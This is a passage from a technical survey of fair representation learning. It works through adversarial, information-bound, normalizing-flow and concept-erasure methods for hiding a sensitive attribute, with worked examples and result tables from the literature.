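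The four applicants from the LFR example show how an update works. Their savings x are 2 and 1 in group S = 0, and 0.5 and 0 in group S = 1. Let the code be z = x + cS, so the encoder can add a constant c to the codes of group 1, and let the adversary be h(z) = σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function. At the start, c = 0, a = −1 and b = 1.

| Stage | Codes, group 0 | Codes, group 1 | Average h, group 0 | Average h, group 1 | A(h) |
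|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| After the encoder's step | 2, 1 | 0.72, 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| After the adversary's step | 2, 1 | 0.72, 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

The slope of A(h) with respect to c is −0.216, so a step of size 1 to reduce A(h) raises c to 0.216 and moves the codes of group 1 towards those of group 0. The adversary then updates its own weights to increase A(h), which changes a to −1.21 and b to 1.01 and reverses most of the reduction. In real training the steps are much smaller, and the encoder's step also depends on the losses on Y and on the reconstruction.

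At the end of this update, A(h) is 0.28, yet a bank with a cut-off at 0.9 can still separate the groups perfectly. Even rounding the adversary's own outputs to 0 or 1 would separate them. The theorem that A(h) limits every bank's gap applies only to the best possible adversary, but a producer measures A(h) during training with its current adversary.

Madras and colleagues chose this objective over log loss because log loss favours the larger group. In their example, 95% of people belong to group 0, and the code is a single on/off unit:

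| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Z = 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Group 0 is more likely for both codes, so an adversary with the lowest log loss guesses group 0 for everyone, which corresponds to a gap of zero. But a bank that approves only people with Z = 1 accepts 40% of group 1 and about 3% of group 0, a gap of 0.37. The example somewhat understates how useful log loss is, because the adversary's probabilities for S = 1 are 3% and 40% before rounding, and the encoder can learn from that difference.

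Madras and colleagues also defined an objective for equalised odds, which requires equal error rates in the two groups instead of equal approval rates. Its adversary receives Y as well as the code. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) reports results for both versions on Adult. The parity version had a parity gap of 0.029 but an equalised-odds gap (the sum of the differences in both kinds of error) of 0.244. The equalised-odds version had a parity gap of 0.125 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.074. An encoder trained for one criterion can therefore do badly on the other.

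To test transfer, Madras and colleagues trained an encoder on Heritage Health with age above 70 as S. They left out the predictor and relied on the decoder to keep the code informative, because otherwise the adversary would remove whatever the original target did not need. Classifiers then used the codes to predict ten medical conditions. For seven of the ten, LAFTR's codes gave the smallest equalised-odds gap among the five methods.

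A probe predicted age group from LAFTR's codes with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group. When the adversary received only the predictor's output and Y, the probe reached 78.7%, the same as with no fairness training. That version still had an MMD between the groups of 0.000034, close to LAFTR's 0.000027, so a very small MMD did not mean that the code hid age any better.

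### Why a weak adversary gives false comfort

Edwards and Storkey proved that if a classifier belongs to a given family of functions, its discrimination cannot exceed that of the best adversary in that family. But the bank can use a classifier from outside the family. In the Adult experiments of Madras and colleagues, the adversary had one hidden layer of eight units, and a bank can easily train a larger network.

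Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, tested what happens then. They trained three adversarial methods on Adult and attacked the codes with predictors of S from outside the training family. For LAFTR, the attacker was a network with three layers of 200 units. For the other two, a simple preprocessing step was enough. They scored predictions of S by balanced accuracy, which converts directly into a gap that a bank could produce:

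| Method | Accuracy on income | Predicting S, training family | Predicting S, outside attack | Gap from the outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 49 points |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | 70 points |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | 69 points |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | not applicable | 59.6% | 19 points |

A producer that tested MaxEnt-ARL's code with MaxEnt-ARL's own adversary would have concluded that the code hid sex perfectly. LAFTR looked poor even when tested with its own adversary, whose 72.1% accuracy already allows a gap of 44 points. The table has only one setting of each method, and LAFTR might have hidden more with a larger weight on its adversary.

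Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) discovered the preprocessing attack in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. The attack is standard scaling, which subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, as many people routinely do before training a classifier. After scaling, a predictor no more complex than the original adversary could easily recover S. Some of the adversarial codes even led to wider parity gaps than a network trained without regard to fairness. LFR's assignment vectors had a similar weakness when the column weight was tiny.

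Adversarial training can fail to hide S if the adversary is badly trained, even when its family is large enough. Balunović and colleagues constructed a two-column example where a perfect code exists. Group 0 forms two clouds of points around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 forms two around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). Y is 1 if both columns have the same sign. If the encoder leaves group 0 unchanged and multiplies both columns by −1 for group 1, the groups have the same distribution, and the sign of the first column predicts Y almost without error. In 100 runs from different random starts, adversarial training rarely found a code that hid S.

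*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) describes a way to make the training more stable, but warns that a strong adversary may find information that a weak one missed. It suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a bank can always use a stronger predictor than the strongest adversary used in training.

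### A variant based on entropy

An adversary that always predicts S wrongly reveals it as completely as one that is always right, because a bank can reverse its answers. MaxEnt-ARL therefore trains the encoder to push the adversary's predicted probabilities towards equality, where their entropy is highest.

*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) refines this for attributes with many values, such as a person's identity. Its encoder produces a target part, meant to predict Y, and a residual part, meant to absorb S. After training, the producer discards the residual part. A network can easily make an adversary confuse people who look nothing alike while still letting it tell similar people apart. The paper's "focal entropy" therefore gives more weight to confusion among the k values of S most similar to the true one.

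They describe the ideal as putting half the probability on the similar values and half on the rest. But with 100 values and k = 5, as in one of their experiments, the printed formula puts 95% on the five similar values.

On Adult, Klein and Nabi set k to the number of groups, which leaves no dissimilar values, so the method reduces to ordinary entropy. They report 85% accuracy on the target and 62% for an adversary predicting S, compared with 85% and 65% for MaxEnt-ARL. They took the figures for competing methods from earlier papers. If S is sex, as in most work on Adult, always guessing "man" is right about 67% of the time, so the 62% and 65% are probably due more to poor adversaries than to how well the attribute is hidden. Their method's advantage on this dataset could also come from the split into two parts or from the choice of settings.

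### Limiting the information directly

*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) replaced the adversary with an upper bound on the mutual information I(Z; S). The encoder receives only X, so the bureau needs S for training but not for new applicants.

The derivation starts from two ways of adding up what Z reveals about X and S together:

I(Z; S) + I(Z; X | S) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; S | X).

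The last term is zero, because the encoder computes Z from X and random noise, and someone who already knows X learns nothing more about S from Z. Therefore

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S).

The second term on the right is H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S), where H is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to describe something. Nobody knows H(X | Z, S) exactly, but a decoder that receives both Z and S gives an upper estimate of it, namely the decoder's average log loss R. This leads to

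I(Z; S) ≤ I(Z; X) + R − H(X | S).

Training minimises the first two terms. I(Z; X) is small if the code is heavily compressed, and R is small if the decoder can rebuild the record. As in the variational fair autoencoder, the decoder already receives S, so the encoder minimises these terms by leaving S out of the code.

Suppose a record X has two yes/no columns, each with both answers equally common. One column repeats S, and the other, B, is independent of S. Then H(X | S) is one bit.

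| Code | I(Z; X) | R | Bound | True I(Z; S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both columns | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same for everyone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only, with a decoder that ignores Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bound doesn't distinguish the second code from the third, so the loss for predicting Y has to favour the useful one. In the last row, a bad decoder makes a perfectly fair code look unfair. A bad adversary makes an unfair code look fair, because its log loss is an upper estimate of H(S | Z), so H(S) minus that loss is a lower bound on I(Z; S). Moyer and colleagues trace the failures of adversarial training to this error.

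The bureau still cannot use the bound to give a regulator a figure, because H(X | S) is an unknown property of the data. Moyer and colleagues leave this term out because it does not change during training. They also have to approximate I(Z; X), by comparing the code distributions of each pair of people in a batch.

They compared the method on Adult with the variational fair autoencoder and an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues. The last column below gives the smallest gap between groups implied by the probe's accuracy. Always guessing the larger group gives 67.5% accuracy. A probe can do better only by correctly identifying some of the other 32.5%, so the gap is at least (accuracy − 0.675) / 0.325.

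| Method | Accuracy on income | Probe's accuracy on S | Gap of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational fair autoencoder | 84.2% | 88.2% | 64 points |
| Xie and colleagues | 83.1% | 88.8% | 66 points |
| Moyer and colleagues | 84.2% | 77.6% | 31 points |

The information bound hid S much better at the same accuracy, but a bank could still have treated men and women very differently. On German credit the three methods performed about equally. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage Xie and colleagues had reported for their own method. A new adversary trained after the encoder predicted S easily, although the one trained alongside the encoder had predicted it badly.

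### From information to the parity gap

A limit on mutual information also limits the gap because of Pinsker's inequality. Under this inequality, the KL divergence between two distributions, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), is at least twice the square of their total variation distance.

Let π₀ and π₁ be the groups' shares of the population. I(Z; S) is the average divergence between a group's distribution of codes and the distribution for the whole population. Since group 0 makes up part of the population, its total variation distance from the whole is only π₁TV, and that of group 1 is π₀TV. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each group gives

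I(Z; S) ≥ π₀ × 2(π₁TV)² + π₁ × 2(π₀TV)² = 2π₀π₁TV².

Because no gap exceeds TV,

gap ≤ √(I(Z; S) / (2π₀π₁)).

For the three-code table at the start, this gives the same ceiling of 0.24 as before. With two groups of equal size, the producer must keep the mutual information below about 0.007 bits to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points.

Gupta and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind using a slightly sharper inequality than Pinsker's. But their proof bounds the gap by the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which is 2TV, although TV is enough. This roughly doubles the bound, to 0.49 in the example. The theorem is still correct, and it also covers attributes with more than two values.

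### A contrastive estimate

Moyer's bound depends on a decoder that can rebuild every column, and a code that allows this has to keep most of the record. Gupta and colleagues estimate I(Z; X | S) without a decoder. For each applicant, they take M codes from people in the same group, including the applicant's own, and train a function f to score how well each code matches the applicant's record. The estimate is the average of

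log [exp f(z, x, s) / ((1/M) Σⱼ exp f(zⱼ, x, s))],

where z is the applicant's own code. It is high if f scores the right code well above the others. Because all the candidates come from one group, information about S doesn't help to pick out the right one. The average cannot exceed log M, so with 64 candidates it registers at most six bits, however much the code retains. An underestimate here raises the bound on I(Z; S), which is the safe direction.

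For the other term, I(Z; X), they use the KL penalty of a variational autoencoder, which is an upper bound. To keep the code useful, they reward I(Y; Z | S) instead of I(Y; Z), the information about Y. Rewarding I(Y; Z) also rewards information about S whenever Y and S are correlated, while I(Y; Z | S) counts only the information about Y that the code adds to S. This can go wrong if a column's meaning reverses between groups, so that high values predict repayment in one and default in the other. Keeping the column then earns a high reward, although a bank that does not know S can't use it.

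In most of their experiments, Gupta and colleagues gave the contrastive term twice the weight that the derivation requires, because this worked better. With that weight, the training loss is no longer an upper bound on I(Z; S). The theorem still links the true mutual information to the gap, but the training loss does not show how large that information is.

To compare methods, they trained each one at many settings and trained classifiers with 50 hidden units on the scaled codes. They plotted average accuracy against the largest parity gap in five runs, and summarised each plot by the share of the possible area that the method covered. A higher share is better.

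| Method | Approach | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | contrastive bound | 0.307 | 0.319 |
| *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* | information bound and adversary | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| Moyer and colleagues | bound with decoder | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR | adversary | 0.155 | not applicable |
| MaxEnt-ARL | adversary | 0.144 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | adversary | 0.087 | 0.156 |

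LAFTR has no result for Heritage Health because it needs a binary attribute and the experiment divided patients into nine age bands. The inventors of the winning method made the comparison, but the ranking on Adult fits the theory. The methods that rely on an adversary alone did worst, and the decoder limited how well Moyer's bound performed. The method that combines a bound with an adversary uses I(Z; X) as the upper bound on I(Z; S). This bound is very loose and also penalises harmless information, and according to Gupta and colleagues it prevented the method from reaching high accuracy.

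Their own method also needs fairly little extra training to adjust. A producer who wants 30 different compromises between accuracy and fairness can train one model for 200 rounds, then change the fairness weight in small steps and train for 20 more rounds after each change. This takes 780 rounds instead of 6,000, and the results on Adult are equally good.

### One invertible map per group

To find the best predictor of S, the producer has to calculate the density of codes in each group. An ordinary neural encoder makes this intractable because many records can lead to the same code, and one would have to find them all. Balunović and colleagues therefore use normalizing flows, networks made of invertible layers, in which each code comes from exactly one record. They train one flow for each group, f₀ and f₁. The density of codes in group s is then

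log pᶻₛ(z) = log pₛ(fₛ⁻¹(z)) + log |det ∂fₛ⁻¹(z)/∂z|,

where pₛ is the density of the group's original records. The last term corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes the space around z.

Suppose savings are normally distributed in both groups, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in group 0, and mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in group 1. With f₀(x) = (x − 3)/2 and f₁(x) = x − 1, both groups' codes are standard normal. In group 0, the code z = 0.5 comes from savings of 4, where the density is 0.176. f₀ halves all distances, so the density of the code is twice that, 0.352. In group 1, the same code comes from savings of 1.5, where the density is 0.352, and f₁ leaves distances unchanged. The code therefore has the same density in both groups, and the best predictor of S can only guess. If f₀(x) were x − 3, group 0's codes would be more spread out than group 1's, and the total variation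 distance between the two distributions of codes would be 0.32.

Training minimises

γ(L₀ + L₁) + (1 − γ)L_Y,

where L_Y is the loss on the target and L₀ and L₁ are the KL divergences between the two code distributions, one in each direction. The KL divergences stand in for the total variation distance, which has no useful gradient. After training, the producer draws records, encodes them and counts how often the best predictor guesses each group. With about 3,500 draws per group, the resulting ceiling on the gap is within 5 points of the true distance with 95% confidence. Since the draws come from a known density, the producer can make as many as it likes.

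The maps are invertible, so anyone who has them and knows an applicant's group can recover the whole record from the code. Accuracy falls because applicants from different groups can share a code. In the example, savings of 5 in group 0 and of 2 in group 1 both become z = 1, and a bank that does not know S has to treat these applicants alike even if one is much more likely to repay. Training with a loss on Y makes the maps more likely to pair applicants with similar chances of repaying.

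For categorical records, the method of Balunović and colleagues needs no neural network. It ranks the possible records by how common they are in each group and gives records of the same rank the same code. For example, if three kinds of record have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in group 0, and of 20%, 50% and 30% in group 1, the codes have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in both groups. This matching minimises the total variation distance among all one-to-one maps, but it may pair people with opposite outcomes. A second matching pairs only records with the same predicted outcome. The producer chooses between the two matchings at random, with a probability that sets the balance between fairness and accuracy.

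### What the flows need to know

Unlike the information bounds, the method requires the bureau to know S for every new applicant, so that it can choose the right map, and to know the density of records in each group. In practice the bureau has to estimate these densities. If each estimate is within a total variation distance of ε/2 from the truth, the ceiling on the gap rises by at most ε. But Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that one often cannot calculate ε, so for real data the guarantee applies only to the estimated densities. They also trained networks to predict S from the codes of real people, and the accuracies stayed within the calculated limits. For Adult, the limit was a balanced accuracy of 61.1%, or a gap of 22 points, and the attack reached 59.6%.

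Density estimation is easier with fewer columns, so they dropped many of them. This reduced a network's accuracy only from 85.0% to 84.4% on Adult, but from 80.1% to 76.1% on Heritage Health. In their main result on Heritage Health, flows cut a classifier's parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 while accuracy fell by 3.9%. Dropping columns had already lowered accuracy by 4 points, so the total loss was roughly twice as large.

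The price is higher still when S and Y are closely linked. In the Communities and Crime dataset, the records describe places, S reflects their racial composition and Y is whether violent crime is above the median:

| Weight on fairness γ | Total variation distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 85% |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 85% |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 69% |

The first reductions lower accuracy very little, but with a distance of 0.53 a hostile user can still produce a gap of 53 points. Lowering the maximum gap to 23 points reduces accuracy by another 14 points.

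Two years later, Jovanović and colleagues asked whether a producer could compute any of these guarantees from a finite set of records and use it as a certificate. The bounds on the gap from Madras and colleagues and from Gupta and colleagues depend on quantities that nobody can calculate exactly for a neural encoder, and training only approximates them. The bound for fair normalizing flows comes closer because it accounts for a finite sample, but it needs a density estimate of known accuracy. Such estimates exist only under restrictive assumptions, for example about how smoothly the density varies.

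## Removing the attribute from the embeddings of a trained network

The producers described so far all trained their own encoders. Today the encoder is often a large network that another organisation has trained on text, images or tables. Its output for a record, called an embedding, can serve many tasks. Hospitals, for example, can share embeddings of chest X-rays instead of the images, which saves storage and computing. But these embeddings can reveal more about a patient than the agreed task requires, as He, Li and colleagues explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026).

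Retraining such a network to hide S usually takes too much compute, so the producer removes S from the embeddings afterwards or inserts a small layer into the network to do so. Researchers call this concept erasure.

### Removing one direction

Suppose an embedding has two units and there are four people:

| Person | S | Embedding | Plain projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
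| 2 | 0 | (−2, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| 3 | 1 | (1.5, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | (0.5, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −1) |

The average embedding is (−1, 0) in group 0 and (1, 0) in group 1, so the averages differ only in the first unit. A plain projection sets that unit to 0 for everyone, so both averages become (0, 0).

Once the groups have the same average embedding, no linear score can predict the attribute S better than a constant under a convex loss such as the log loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each person's score with their group's average score cannot increase the average loss. Since the group averages are equal, everyone then gets the same score, so a constant does at least as well as the original scores. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) also proves the converse, that if the average embeddings differ, some linear score beats a constant under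 the log loss. LFR's Lz = 0 is the same condition applied to assignment vectors instead of embeddings.

The result doesn't cover decisions made with a cut-off, because the share of wrong decisions is not a convex loss. After the plain projection, the second unit is still 2 or −2 in group 0 and 1 or −1 in group 1. A bank that approves everyone above 1.5 accepts half of group 0 and nobody from group 1. If it also approves everyone below −1.5, it accepts all of group 0 and still nobody from group 1.

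### What INLP and LEACE guarantee

*Null It Out* (2020), by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict S from the embeddings, removes the direction of the classifier's weights from every embedding, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than guessing. This guarantees that none of the classifiers trained along the way can still predict S.

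This can remove far more than necessary. In the example, a support vector machine, the kind of linear classifier used in *Null It Out*, would score people by the first unit minus half the second. Removing that direction leaves the first unit plus twice the second. The groups still differ on this sum, with averages of −1 and 1, so a second round is necessary, and it deletes the rest of the embedding.

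LEACE removes a single direction when there are two groups, and it changes the embeddings as little as possible. Let δ be the difference between the groups' averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. With w = Σ⁻¹δ, the cleaned embedding is

r(x) = x − δ [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ).

In the example, w points in the same direction as the support vector machine's weights. LEACE moves each person's embedding parallel to the line between the two averages until its score on w is zero. The average squared movement is 1, compared with 1.625 for the plain projection.

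The smaller change to the embeddings helps if an existing classifier has to keep working on them, but it matters less if the bank trains its own classifier. He and colleagues note that two projections that remove the same direction give identical predictions once one refits an unregularised linear model.

In practice, LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 parts of speech from the embeddings of BERT, a language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) likewise found that one projection along the difference between averages protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

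Neither INLP nor LEACE stops nonlinear classifiers from predicting the removed attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to embeddings of words with a male or female association. A linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the association fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. In a test of LEACE, He and colleagues used embeddings of face photographs from four networks, with 85 pairs of attributes as Y and S. A linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, AUCs were 0.54 to 0.55 for linear probes and 0.86 to 0.90 for small neural networks.

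Even a linear classifier can undo part of the benefit if it is trained on the cleaned embeddings. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's profession. They measured the gap between men and women in the share of people in a profession whom the classifier recognised correctly. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the cleaned embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. A bank that trains its own classifier on cleaned embeddings is in the same situation.

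Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain S in encrypted form. Others have tried to come closer to blocking every nonlinear classifier. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear dependence gradually and measure how much usefulness the embedding loses at each step. They found that embeddings from more capable models, which separate different kinds of information better, lose less. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, return to an autoencoder whose decoder receives S. They show that, under their assumptions, erasure is perfect if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is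 independent of S.

### KINDER, step by step

Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, keep the projection but apply it in a larger space, where a linear direction corresponds to a nonlinear function of the original embedding. Their method is a block between the encoder and the rest of the network, and it has four steps:

1. **Lift the embedding.** The block turns each embedding z into a list x of random Fourier features, the cosines that the variational fair autoencoder used to approximate MMD. Mogharabin and colleagues tried lists of 128 to 1,024 features.
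2. **Update the group averages.** For each group s, the block keeps a running average pₛ of the lifted codes. After each batch, pₛ becomes (1 − ρ)pₛ + ρx̄ₛ, where x̄ₛ is the group's average in that batch and ρ sets how quickly old batches fade.
3. **Find the differences.** The block subtracts the overall average from every pₛ. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which the results vary. Two groups give one direction, and G groups give at most G − 1.
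4. **Project.** The block removes these directions from every lifted code. If they are the columns of a matrix U, the cleaned code is r = x − UUᵀx.

KINDER has one average pₛ per group, and each person contributes only to their own group's average. Mogharabin and colleagues call these averages "prototypes", but they are not clusters as in LFR, where a prototype is a learned point and everyone belongs to every prototype to some degree. The cleaned code is a distributed code with hundreds of units.

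The block needs the attribute S only to estimate the averages, so the producer can encode new applicants without knowing their group. The block can be trained together with the network or used afterwards to remove the attribute from a trained network's embeddings.

These four steps make up the simplest version, first-order. The second-order version also removes directions in which the groups' variances and covariances differ, and higher orders do the same for further properties of the distributions. Mogharabin and colleagues used validation data to choose an order between one and five.

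### What equal averages in the lifted space prove

First-order KINDER makes the groups' average lifted codes equal, which is also the purpose of the variational fair autoencoder's MMD penalty. The autoencoder changes the codes z to bring the groups' distributions together, whereas KINDER deletes the part of the lifted code in which the averages differ. In the part that remains, the groups have equal averages but can still have different distributions.

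The leak that LFR's fairness term missed illustrates this. In that example, z is 0 or 1 equally often in group 0 and always 0.5 in group 1. If φ(z) is the lifted code, the groups' averages are ½φ(0) + ½φ(1) and φ(0.5), and KINDER removes the direction between them. The code for 0.5 then lies halfway between the codes for 0 and 1. Group 0 still occupies the two outer points and group 1 the middle, so a bank can identify everyone's group as easily as before.

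Second-order KINDER also removes the line through the outer points, because only group 0 varies along it. The codes then no longer reveal the group, but in a sample of two people from each group, all four would have the same code. In general, higher orders hide more information about S but can also remove more of the information a bank needs.

Mogharabin and colleagues present KINDER as a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on the type of classifier. The claim for all classifiers rests on an affine model, in which each embedding is

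z = Aₛw + bₛ.

Here w is a hidden description of the person, and its distribution is the same in every group. The matrix Aₛ and the vector bₛ depend on the group. Removing every direction in which two groups' versions of the same w differ provably makes the code independent of S.

The four people in the first table fit this model. Let w be 1 or −1, equally often in each group. Group 0's embeddings are (−1, 0) + w(1, 2), and group 1's are (1, 0) + w(0.5, 1). The two versions differ by (1.5, −1) when w = 1 and by (2.5, 1) when w = −1. These differences span the plane, so the projection in the theorem would delete the entire embedding. A projection based on the group averages removes only the first unit, and the second still reveals S.

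The theorem therefore covers a different projection from the one KINDER computes. For KINDER's projection, Mogharabin and colleagues prove that removing every direction in which the chosen averages differ makes them equal, provided the averages are known exactly. Full independence follows only if those averages determine the whole distribution of the cleaned code, which the researchers acknowledge is a much stronger condition.

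They also measured what remained after cleaning on Moji, a set of tweets in which Y is the sentiment and S is whether the author writes in African-American or Standard American English. Dependence here means the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for two groups is MMD² times a constant. All values except those in the last column are relative to the lifted code before cleaning.

| Version | Gap between averages | Dependence on S | Relative change in the code |
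|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| First-order | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.155 |
| Second-order | 0.679 | 0.687 | 0.362 |
| Third-order | 0.563 | 0.433 | 0.540 |

The first-order result is surprising because, in theory, the gap between the averages should be near zero, but the measured gap barely changed. The estimated direction may have missed most of the difference, in which case the guarantee for exact averages would have little bearing on this experiment. The third-order version changed the code by more than half its size and still left over 40% of the measured dependence.

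### KINDER's results

Mogharabin and colleagues compared KINDER with INLP, LEACE and other erasure methods on text, images and medical records. The table below shows results for two text datasets with BERT embeddings. BIOS contains biographies, with profession as Y and gender as S. The gap is the difference between groups in the share of people correctly recognised, for the class where that difference is largest.

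| Dataset | Measure | No erasure | LEACE | KINDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS, main results | Accuracy | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| | Largest gap | 47.3 points | 45.2 points | 41.5 points |
| BIOS, average of three runs | Accuracy | 80.1% | 79.4% | 82.1% |
| | Largest gap | 52.4 points | 47.9 points | 48.0 points |
| Moji, main results | Accuracy | 80.1% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| | Largest gap | 25.6 points | 26.3 points | 16.7 points |

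KINDER has a clear fairness advantage on Moji. On BIOS, that advantage disappears in the three-run average, where LEACE also had a smaller typical gap across professions (13.0 points against 14.3), but KINDER was still more accurate. Some of its higher accuracy may come from the lift, since the cosines let a simple classifier use nonlinear features it could not compute from BERT's embeddings. Neither comparison includes the lift without the projection, which would have shown how much the lift contributes.

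The medical results are similarly mixed. On intensive care records, with death in hospital as Y, the combined fairness gap by race in the main results was 15.4 points with KINDER and 23.2 without it, with accuracy about 92% either way. But averaged over three runs, the gap was 22.1 points with KINDER and 20.6 without. The improvement held up better when the task was to outline structures in images of the eye. For the combination of race, gender and ethnicity with the worst outlines, overlap with the correct outline over three runs was 65.9% without KINDER and 70.2% with it, compared with 69.2% for LEACE.

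### Separating the sensitive part

Two other designs from 2026 reserve part of the network for S. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides the units of an embedding into a fair part and a sensitive part, and the classifier uses only the fair part. It trains the encoder and the division together.

For each unit j, the method computes

bⱼ = Vₛ / (Vᵧ + Vₛ),

where Vᵧ is the unit's variance among people with the same outcome, and Vₛ its variance among people in the same group. If bⱼ is above 0.5, the unit joins the fair part. This happens when Y explains more of the unit's variance than S does. A unit can therefore join the fair part even if it reveals a good deal about S. If Y explains 40% of its variance and S explains 35%, bⱼ is 0.65 / (0.60 + 0.65) = 0.52. A penalty on HSIC then has to reduce the dependence on S in the fair part, while a reward increases it in the sensitive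 part.

Shkabrii and colleagues prove that the largest difference between groups' average scores is at most a constant times √(d × HSIC), where d is the number of units in the fair part. The theorem assumes a linear classifier and a linear kernel, so, like the proof for LFR, it does not cover decisions made by applying a cut-off to the scores. In their experiments, FairSplit's balance of accuracy and fairness was competitive with that of existing methods, and versions with a smaller fair part tended to be fairer. Unlike many competitors, FairSplit also handles more than two outcomes and more than two groups.

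*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) leaves the pre-trained network unchanged and attaches two sets of small trainable layers called adapters. One set learns to predict Y and the other S. It then shortens the sensitive embedding to a length of at most C, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation Cσ to each unit, and passes the result to the classifier together with the task embedding.

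Shortening limits what the noisy part can reveal. Any two people's sensitive embeddings are at most 2C apart, so the total variation distance between the groups' noisy versions is at most 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limits the gap to 68 percentage points when σ = 1 and 16 when σ = 5. As with other random codes, the limit holds only if a single draw is stored per person.

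The task embedding has no such limit. Tang and colleagues reduce the information about S in it with an HSIC penalty and a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predictions. On two sets of face photographs and on BIOS, their method lowered the accuracy of attackers who tried to predict S and narrowed the gaps in predictions, with competitive accuracy on Y. The noise probably accounts for only part of these improvements, since both penalties have the same aims.

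### A fair foundation model for tables

A tabular foundation model is a network pre-trained on many tables. A bank can give it labelled records as examples, along with the records of new applicants, and the model predicts the applicants' outcomes without further training. The bank therefore has no training step in which to add a fairness penalty.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues therefore built the penalty into pre-training in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). They generated 300,000 artificial tables and picked a random column in each as the sensitive attribute S. Their model, FairTFM, predicts both Y and S from a shared code, with DANN's gradient reversal layer in front of the predictor of S. Because S changes from table to table, the network learns to hide whichever column the user marks as sensitive. The user supplies S for the labelled examples but not for new applicants.

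Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from US census data, one for each combination of five targets, three sensitive attributes and eight states. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding S. The equalised-odds gap here is the larger of the two differences in error rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, a foundation model without a fairness penalty | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
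| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.107 | 0.134 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.059 | 0.072 |

With λ = 0.7, FairTFM was as accurate as logistic regression and had clearly smaller gaps. The comparison with TabPFNv2.5 overstates how much accuracy is lost to fairness, because FairTFM uses a smaller and simpler network. On the Alabama income prediction task, a probe for S had an average AUC of 0.783 on the original columns and 0.542 on FairTFM's codes with λ = 25. Since FairTFM relies on an adversary, a stronger probe might recover more information about S.

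Thirteen years after LFR was published, Kenfack and colleagues compared it directly with FairTFM on the same income task. They encoded the records with FairTFM, Fairlearn's version of LFR and Fairlearn's Correlation Remover, then trained three kinds of classifier on each set of codes, with gender, race and age as S in turn. With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and gender as S, FairTFM's codes gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than LFR's. The other cases showed a similar trend. The Correlation Remover made XGBoost's predictions much less fair and worked best with logistic regression, as one would expect from a method that removes only linear correlation.

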